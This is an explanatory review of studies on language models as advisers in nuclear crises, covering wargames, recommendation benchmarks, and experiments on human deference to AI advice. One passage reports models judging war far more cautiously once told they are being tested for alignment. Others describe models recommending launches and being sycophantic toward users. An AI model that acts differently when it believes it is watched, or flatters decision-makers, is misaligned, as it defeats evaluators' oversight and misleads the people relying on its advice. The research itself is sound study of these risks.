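The language of the reasoning made much more difference. The table also shows an unintended effect of telling the model to reason in English. In the main experiment, which used the same English prompt without any instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, even though the instruction had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

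When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs or millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. In the English runs of the main experiment, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of the atomic bombings, influences what the model associates with them. This is plausible but unproven. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which may have introduced differences, but translation can't explain the effect of asking for Japanese reasoning in an English prompt.

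The other five models launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, and one of its Japanese answers included the correct observation that the game set no penalty for launching. The rules gave no value to the lives of Beta's people, so launching followed the goals in the prompt, while refusing reflected a value that the prompt did not include. Most people would prefer a model that refused, but a leader relying on one would need to know which recommendations came from the leader's stated goals and which came from values the model had acquired in training.

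### A wider set of questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real states in the decision-maker's role, and the models had no contest to win. They repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

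In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, and almost all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

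GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results give an idea of how much the design matters:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in every game |
| Touchent | Advise a state that is certain to win if it launches | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
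| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These rates measure different things, so the table can't show which design change had which effect. But someone who read only one of the studies could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was peaceful or that it was dangerous, depending on the study.

The set of options also shaped the answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. In arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, they rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Payne's models never made a concession, while the models in Jensen's study proposed conditional deals when they could write their own answers. The two studies used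 different models and questions, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that AI models are generally incapable of compromise.

### Would the model give the same advice again?

Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the disagreement was minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another.

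Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and something milder in the rest. If two officials each ask it the same question once, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that only one of them will get the nuclear recommendation. Each will see a single answer with a reason attached, and no sign that the model could easily have answered differently.

Across all the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the acting state was North Korea, compared with about 10% when it was the United States. This difference could come from prejudice in the training data, but it could also reflect good advice, since a weaker state may depend more on nuclear threats and some states' doctrines provide for early nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call it a bias. Sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic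 nuclear strike had smaller effects. They increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

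### Can users make a model more cautious?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that the early wargames caused too much alarm, because users can reduce escalation without technical skill. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Each country's actions scored from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

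| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Medium temperature (0.5 instead of 1.0) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Very low temperature (0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The instructions to reflect added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. In the unchanged game, countries took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions each, or about six across all ten runs. With the instruction to reflect on de-escalation, they took none. A summary of academic research on escalation helped much less, lowering the average score by 8%.

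These small changes had large effects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious adviser. But the same sensitivity would let an aggressive or careless official make the advice more aggressive with a sentence or two. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the lower scores could reflect countries giving up things they should have defended. An adviser that always recommends restraint would score very well in this game but could lead an opponent to expect no resistance.

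Lowering the temperature can also hide how close a decision was. If a model assigns nearly equal probabilities to a conventional and a nuclear threat, a temperature near zero will make it give the slightly likelier answer every time. The officials in the earlier example would then agree with each other, but they would have no chance of discovering that the other answer was almost as likely.

### Newer models and the effect of being tested

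OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's tournament. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on a simpler question that did not mention nuclear weapons. Each model played a leader and rated, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to start a full-scale war. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each set to "low" or "high".

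The models' average rating for willingness to go to war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The rating fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models before Chupilkin added the sentence, but afterwards civilian victims had the largest influence on 12.

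Chupilkin's method partly addresses the problem, raised earlier, that a leader may not know what value judgements a model's advice contains. A government could vary one fact at a time to estimate how much weight a model gives to winning and to civilian lives. But if the model could tell it was being tested, it might weigh them differently in a real crisis.

Fiction could mislead in the opposite direction. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Those refusals are themselves a result, and the game removed them. Peaceful people bomb cities in video games because they know nobody will die, and a model may advise a launch in a game for the same reason. Wargames with human players have this weakness too, but researchers can compare people's conduct in games with what governments have done in real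 crises. AI models have no public record in real nuclear crises to compare with.

Models appeared much milder in a study closer to ordinary policy training. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had received in exercises about Taiwan, the Middle East, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, and showed little of the ruthless reasoning seen in Payne's games. However, they chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students tended to.

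The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students' choices little more often than chance. The students' answers weren't necessarily right, so this doesn't mean the models chose badly.

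### Playing a leader and advising one

The main objection to using these studies as evidence about decision support is that the models played leaders, not advisers. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He gave his models a character, a rivalry and a game to win, and they had to act. A staff officer would more likely ask a model to summarise intelligence, list several options and explain what could go wrong with each. The leader could then reject every option, though whether leaders would do so under pressure is a separate question.

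The objection is a strong reason not to treat Payne's rates of nuclear use as forecasts. It also applies to Rivera and colleagues and to Chupilkin, whose models had to play leaders. It is weaker against Touchent and against Jensen and colleagues, who asked for recommendations, although a forced choice from a short list of options is still far from a real consultation. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave quite differently from the public model inside it. Someone would have to test that particular system, as Wood and colleagues' advice to name the system implies.

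The objection weakens the findings about consistency less. An adviser may reasonably change its recommendation when the facts change, and perhaps when it is advising a different country, but not because somebody asked again, reordered the options, or told it to reason in Japanese. Such inconsistency matters whether a model is choosing an action or only ranking options for a president. A single answer does not reveal it, but staff could detect some of it by asking the same question many times in different ways, which is easy in a slow crisis and much harder in the last minutes of an alarm.

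It is less clear that people would be more consistent. Kennedy's advisers disagreed with one another during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and some changed their minds. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so nobody knows whether an expert asked the same question twice, with no memory of the first answer, would repeat it more often than the models did.

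## Do people defer to AI advice under pressure?

Some people defer to AI advice under pressure. In a small experiment about an imaginary nuclear crisis, 31% of participants launched a strike when an AI adviser that had always been right recommended one against the visible evidence, compared with 9% of participants who had no adviser. Cadets at the US Military Academy were harder to mislead than civilians of the same age, though in a much less frightening task. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a head of state. Even a president who distrusts AI may depend on officers who trust it.

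### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the fatal Patriot accidents of 2003 partly to an error in automated identification and partly to a standing practice of relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) counts the USS Vincennes' fatal attack on the Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew disregarded the ship's correct data.

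To measure these errors, researchers ask people for an answer, show them some advice and let them change their minds. If the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible results:

| | Person switches | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Rates of automation bias and algorithm aversion mean little separately, because a person who always ignored AI would show no automation bias and one who always followed it would show no algorithm aversion. Suppose an AI identifies 90 of 100 aircraft correctly and an operator working alone identifies 75. The operator would make 25 mistakes by ignoring the AI, 10 by always following it, and five by catching half of its mistakes and otherwise following it. Training operators who always follow the AI to ignore it would eliminate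 their automation bias but raise their mistakes from 10 to 25.

AI already gives good advice on some military tasks. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. In a nuclear alarm, the type of error matters as well as the number, because launching on a false warning and waiting out a real one have very different consequences.

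People can also make errors of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people who review safety in civilian nuclear power may take a system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may have been unable to detect the problem. An officer watching a screen from which software has filtered out false missile tracks could make the same mistake. None of the experiments below tested for this mistake.

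### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described that AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

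People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it agreed with a person's first answer about half the time, and few people would change an answer that the adviser had just confirmed. People must therefore have changed their answers in almost half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% at higher scores and fell to 16% at the highest. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and switching includes correct use of the advice as well as automation bias. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice, whose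 accuracy in using AI advice rose with their AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

People also deferred to other people. They switched their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the two errors using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

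| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

After adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, a statistical model estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are about twice those in the table, mainly because the model covered only rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

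The last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret because it seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice even when they were already right, the AI agreed, and they kept their answer. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with advice. That is so close to the table's 516 that the table seems to include every such round. If the cadets' first answers were as good as during practice, rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer would account for roughly 200 of the 229 apparent rejections. That would weaken the paper's conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The result on automation bias still holds, but the study gives little idea of how often cadets rejected advice that would have corrected a wrong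 answer.

Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but the tested advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others, so the results couldn't show whether the cadets' trust matched a system's real accuracy.

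The study also does not establish that training made the difference. The cadets knew much more about AI, but in the statistical model a person's AI background had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong advice. Military discipline or taking the task more seriously could also explain the gap. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to accept help. They also took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

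Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The results are encouraging about the officers who might one day monitor the warning screens, but they are much weaker evidence about a president, who has no such training and would face a far more demanding situation than a ten-second quiz.

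### A nuclear alarm with an AI adviser

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports an experiment closer to a nuclear decision. Tao put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. Each participant read descriptions of five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 105 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

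Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an LLM trained on military data. The assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants had. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

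| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, 113 in all. The launch rate was about 23 percentage points higher with the reliable AI. This effect is probably real, but the groups are so small that its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points.

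The participants with the reliable AI also gave higher estimates of the danger, so most of them probably thought they were acting on their own judgement, which the AI had changed. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, so anyone who accepted the AI's 67% forecast would usually have launched. But the AI also recommended a strike, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the forecast. The difference matters because a leader could accept the forecast and still refuse to strike.

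Tao concludes that seeing the AI fail protected people from automation bias. This is promising, since armed forces could easily include such failures in training. But the study included no crisis in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that the indicators seemed to rule out. People who had seen the AI fail might have ignored that warning too, in which case such training would lead people to trust the AI too little instead of too much.

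The experiment also had no group with a human adviser. Tao accepts that a credible person might have swayed participants just as much, and Horowitz and Kahn's results make this quite likely. If so, participants were deferring to advice in general, and taking AI out of the warning centre would not prevent that.

The participants knew that nobody would die, and 68% of them reported no significant relevant expertise. People in a real crisis would be more vigilant, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under much more stress and might have years of good experience with the system. The participants deferred after only four successes, which a forecaster tossing a coin would achieve one time in 16. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose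 accuracy varied. People could therefore find a very good warning system especially hard to doubt when it was wrong.

Tao ran the same experiment on two older LLMs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, ten times each per condition. With no AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5's stated reason for the strike was the warning data, with no mention of the AI's advice. Newer models may do better, but a second AI is not automatically an independent check on the first.

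### When there is time to ask questions

Advisers may behave differently when they have more than 105 seconds. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, held at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The players were experts on technology and the region, not political leaders. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

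The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the people around the table. They treated AI as another source of advice to assess before trusting, and using it slowed the discussion. A good adviser should treat a new source this way. But the exercise had no comparison group, and the experts had come to discuss the effects of AI, which would make anyone more inclined to question it.

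Chivvis and Kavanagh worry, on the other hand, that officials might defer too much to an AI. One expert compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If officials thought the system knew everything, an intelligence analyst might hesitate to contradict it, particularly when time was short. The experts in the exercise had never seen the assistant succeed, and officials who had watched it get 50 smaller crises right might ask fewer questions.

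### Would a president follow the machine?

The defence writer Peter W. Singer thinks researchers worry too much about leaders deferring to AI. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026), he argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. He writes that leaders have plenty of confidence in themselves and would not let an AI choose even a Supreme Court justice. A democratic leader who proposed giving AI control over nuclear weapons would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power, and in China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

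Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. They use it in conventional war to find and hit moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Singer makes a strong case that no government will soon let software launch nuclear weapons on its own. Payne, whose tournament Singer criticises, agrees that nobody is proposing this. Horowitz thinks it plausible that the dangers of AI will make governments more cautious about using it for early warning and strikes. Singer's second claim, that leaders would not follow AI advice against their own judgement, is much weaker.

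Some evidence supports Singer. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Kennedy also rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba in 1962. But the high scorers had just practised the task, and a president has never practised telling a real missile attack from a false one. Kennedy also had days to form his own view of Khrushchev. A president who hears of a missile alarm in the middle of the night has no independent view of whether it is real, and so may have no judgement for the AI to contradict. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* agrees with Singer that machines will not make launch decisions, but predicts that they will change how people think about escalation and risk.

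People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. In the nine-country survey, 43% of respondents called AI dangerous, yet people often changed their answers after advice that was right only half the time. Singer also cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", but a leader could follow AI advice once without trusting it that often.

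A leader who ignored AI would not necessarily make safer decisions. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in December 2023 in which people repeatedly escalated while the AI tried to limit the confrontation. A self-confident president could also reject an AI's correct assessment that an alarm was false. Singer partly makes this point, since he expects overconfident people to misjudge AI and leaders under time pressure to fix on the first ideas they hear. If one of those ideas came from AI, a self-confident leader would then dismiss criticism of it.

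The biggest gap in Singer's argument is that it overlooks how leaders rely on other people. Suppose an AI wrongly labels an event as an attack. If an analyst, a general and the national security adviser each examined the raw data independently, and each had an 80% chance of catching the mistake, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If only the analyst looked at the data and the other two trusted the analyst's report, the chance would be 20%. In both cases the president would hear three people agree. A president could refuse to take any advice from a machine and still act on the AI's mistake, because the general would pass it on as their own opinion.

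### An experiment closer to the real decision

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends studying this problem with experimental wargames. Researchers would simplify a crisis enough to play it dozens or hundreds of times, with AI advice in some games and not in others. Players face the consequences of their choices over several turns, which a survey can't reproduce. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that discussions after a game can reveal how and why players made their decisions.

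Lamparth and colleagues' wargame showed that experienced people are willing to take part in wargames. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also describes crisis games from 2023 in which the players had at least ten years' experience in the field. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and neither study tested deference to AI advice.

A better test would use whole teams, with analysts who see the warning data, officers who give briefings, and a former senior official who decides how to respond. Researchers would randomly give the analysts no assessment, one from an AI, or the same text under a human expert's name. The assessment would usually be right, but would sometimes report an attack that wasn't happening or miss one that was. Some assessments would give only a probability, and others would also recommend a response. Every player would privately estimate the chance of an attack before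 and after each briefing, which would show where a mistake began and who could have stopped it. Some teams would have six minutes to decide, and others would have several days.

This would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken launches from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 60 teams in each group. Three groups would require about 180 teams, compared with the 48 in Lamparth and colleagues' study, and testing different deadlines or types of advice would require more. Each team could play several crises, but a team that noticed the AI make a mistake would trust it less the next time, as Tao's participants did. Governments could avoid some of the cost by varying the AI's advice in their own nuclear exercises. The participants would then be the officers who stand watch, but the results would probably be secret.

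## Can AI shape a decision before the leader makes it?

AI can shape a decision long before the leader makes it, because it helps determine what information the leader sees, how dangerous the situation looks and which responses are presented. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems are starting to influence whether and when states go to war. A president who would never follow a machine's advice during a crisis could still inherit choices that software and its users made weeks earlier. But the same software could show leaders motives and options they would otherwise miss.

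### One briefing, step by step

In this invented crisis, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have been arguing over a strait for two months. A's president is about to hear a briefing on B's mobile missile launchers.

A month ago, A's staff asked an AI system where to point their satellites. It suggested three of B's missile bases where it had detected some activity, so the satellites began photographing them daily instead of weekly. Each base's launchers have a 10% chance of being out on a routine exercise on any given day. Over 30 days, weekly photographs of the three bases would catch about one exercise, and daily photographs would catch about nine. The briefing therefore shows a sharp rise in launcher activity, although B has done nothing new.

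A year ago, a team also had to decide how likely an attack must be for a warning to reach the president, and it set the threshold at a 20% chance within a week. This threshold, by the formula used for the umbrella, treats a missed warning as four times as bad as a needless briefing. The president has never heard of it. Today's estimate, inflated by the extra photographs, is 24%, so there would have been no meeting if the threshold had been 25%.

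An LLM then drafts the summary. It could write that B has moved 12 launchers "into firing positions", or that B has moved them "out of bases that A could destroy". Both are true, but the first suggests that B is planning an attack, and the second suggests that B fears one.

The summary ends with three options: destroy the launchers with conventional missiles, threaten B publicly, or put A's nuclear forces on alert. It omits telephoning B's leader because the staff asked for military options. Without deferring to a machine at any point, the president asks sharp questions, rejects the strike and chooses the alert, which looks moderate beside the alternatives.

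Experiments on more ordinary decisions suggest that AI summaries and their placement affect people's judgements. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results on disputed public issues, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash. The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, and they often underestimated its effect. When the summary and reviews conflicted, though, people sided more with the reviews. Unlike these participants, a president seldom has time to read the source material, in this case the intelligence reports behind a summary.

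A fixed list of options can also mislead by separating steps that belong together. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the models that rejected the listed options mostly combined them or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A's president could likewise have raised the alert and telephoned B to explain it.

The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes letting a model estimate which strike option in a war is most likely to end it and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Commanders would treat the results as one input and make the decision themselves. But suppose one strike has a 60% chance of ending the war and a 10% chance of provoking that response, and another has chances of 40% and 2%. Ranking them requires judging how bad a full-scale nuclear war would be. And if the commander asks only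 about strikes, the model will not compare them with a ceasefire offer.

Human staff have always set agendas too, as the American "black book" of strike options shows. AI could change which staff have the most influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that develops and owns a system to gain power, and the richest agencies are likely to build the best ones. If the Pentagon's system is better than the State Department's, briefings may lean towards military options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that the plans LLMs suggest are not ideologically neutral and could gradually change how armed forces think.

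### Synthetic foresight

The fullest theory of this influence is Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, a peer-reviewed article from 2026. Johnson distinguishes forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores possible futures so that planners are less surprised. He argues that generative AI, which can produce text, images and simulations, blurs the two, and calls the result "synthetic foresight". An officer who asks how a crisis could go wrong might receive a story with a percentage, a timeline and animated missile tracks, and could easily mistake it for a forecast.

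One of the three mechanisms Johnson describes is that catastrophic paths become normal in planning. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may begin to expect that response and prepare for it. Analysts have often been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters because such predictions usually turn out wrong, which can hurt their reputations. Software doesn't face that risk, so it could produce these predictions endlessly. This could make officers more ready for nuclear war, but repeatedly seeing a plan end in catastrophe might also put them off the plan.

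AI can also make ambiguous acts look hostile. After the United States bombed Iran in 2025, Iran attacked an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression. A current LLM could easily explain why a government would retaliate without killing anyone. The danger is greater if the system's display reduces that explanation to a label, as in Johnson's fictional Indian system, which marks Pakistan's intentions as "escalatory (high confidence)".

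Finally, both sides may react to machine-made scenarios. In Johnson's other story, set in 2028, an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. After American forces disperse, a Chinese system puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

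To raise its estimate from 82% to 95%, the system must assume that a China planning a strike was about four times as likely to mobilise as one that wasn't. But a frightened China would have mobilised after the American dispersal in either case. The mobilisation was therefore poor evidence about China's original plans, although it may have made war more likely by putting more missiles on alert.

Johnson's argument is theoretical. His two fictional crises, written with help from ChatGPT and other LLMs, can't show how often real officials would behave like his characters. The closest historical parallel is RYAN, the KGB programme that turned Soviet fears into apparent evidence. It suggests that such a loop is possible without generative AI.

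### Seeing the crisis from the other side

The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful, arguing that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders take an opponent's perspective and find ways to de-escalate. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their article, says AI could help leaders distinguish between an opponent's several motives. But Holmes and Wheeler want AI to complement human judgement under human oversight, because it cannot experience fear or trust.

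In the invented crisis, A's president could ask a model to write the briefing that B's leader is probably receiving. It might begin with A's satellites passing over B's missile bases every day. The president could then ask for several explanations of the launchers' movements and for evidence to distinguish them. For example, if B has scattered its launchers but left the warheads in storage, it is more likely to be afraid than about to launch a nuclear attack. Angry or exhausted advisers might not think of this. Kennedy had Llewellyn Thompson, who knew Khrushchev personally, but few presidents will have someone like that for every possible opponent.

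A lack of emotion could also remove a source of restraint. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in the Cuban missile crisis and the two nuclear scares of 1983, people showed better judgement than the doctrine of their day, and that a machine might have learned from that doctrine. This is a good reason to leave the decision to someone who can feel fear, but a weaker objection to an AI adviser, since a model can describe an opponent's fear without feeling it. Today's LLMs are also trained on histories of those crises, not just on doctrine.

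### What can hundreds of simulations show?

Leo Keay makes a different case for AI in a commentary for RUSI. He gives an LLM military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. He then runs scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. In these simulations, states usually turn to nuclear weapons when they are about to lose the regional war, well before their own survival is at stake. The strikes tend to be limited, and decisive victories are rare.

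Keay wants to map the routes a war could take and expose fragile assumptions before a real crisis. He doesn't claim to predict a war. For example, A's plan might assume that B would see a conventional attack on its launchers as limited, but in 40 of 300 simulations, B's commanders lose contact with the launchers and conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. Staff can then investigate whether B's conventional and nuclear missiles share communications. If they do, the plan has a serious weakness, even if the misunderstanding occurred in only one simulation.

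The figure of 40 in 300 would be much less useful as a forecast. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that running one model repeatedly does not remove a bias present in every run. If a model used nuclear weapons in 300 of 1,000 runs, its true rate in that game would probably be between 27% and 33%, but we still wouldn't know whether human leaders would do the same. In League and Dawson's own game, two nuclear-armed states avoided war until the researchers told one of them to settle a border dispute on its own terms. The result shows how one line of instructions might change the outcome, although they ran each version only a few times.

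Simulations may also repeat history instead of exploring alternatives. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

Keay says that tabletop exercises with people support his finding about when states turn to nuclear weapons. This support isn't fully independent, because he co-wrote one such exercise, described in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026), and the model's inputs included lessons from wargames. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture the complexity of a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

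Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, doubt that games between models reveal much about human crises. They point out that public statements about nuclear weapons exaggerate governments' willingness to use them, since deterrence depends on sounding resolute, while private doubts seldom reach the models' training data. This could help explain the escalation found in some simulations. Panda and Reddie still think LLMs can be valuable for building scenarios and helping human players think through an opponent's responses. Johnson worries mostly about simulations that officials treat as predictions, and Keay's case is strongest when officials treat them as prompts for further investigation.

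### Advisers that agree with the user

An LLM that tends to agree with its user, a fault known as sycophancy, is less likely to challenge a leader's assumptions. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines this risk in military decision support. According to a summary by Kwik's institute, the Asser Institute (*Digital yes-men*, 2025), the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, for use in wartime.

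*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When participants discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic model, they became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A leader in a dispute with another state would need an adviser who is willing to challenge their judgement.

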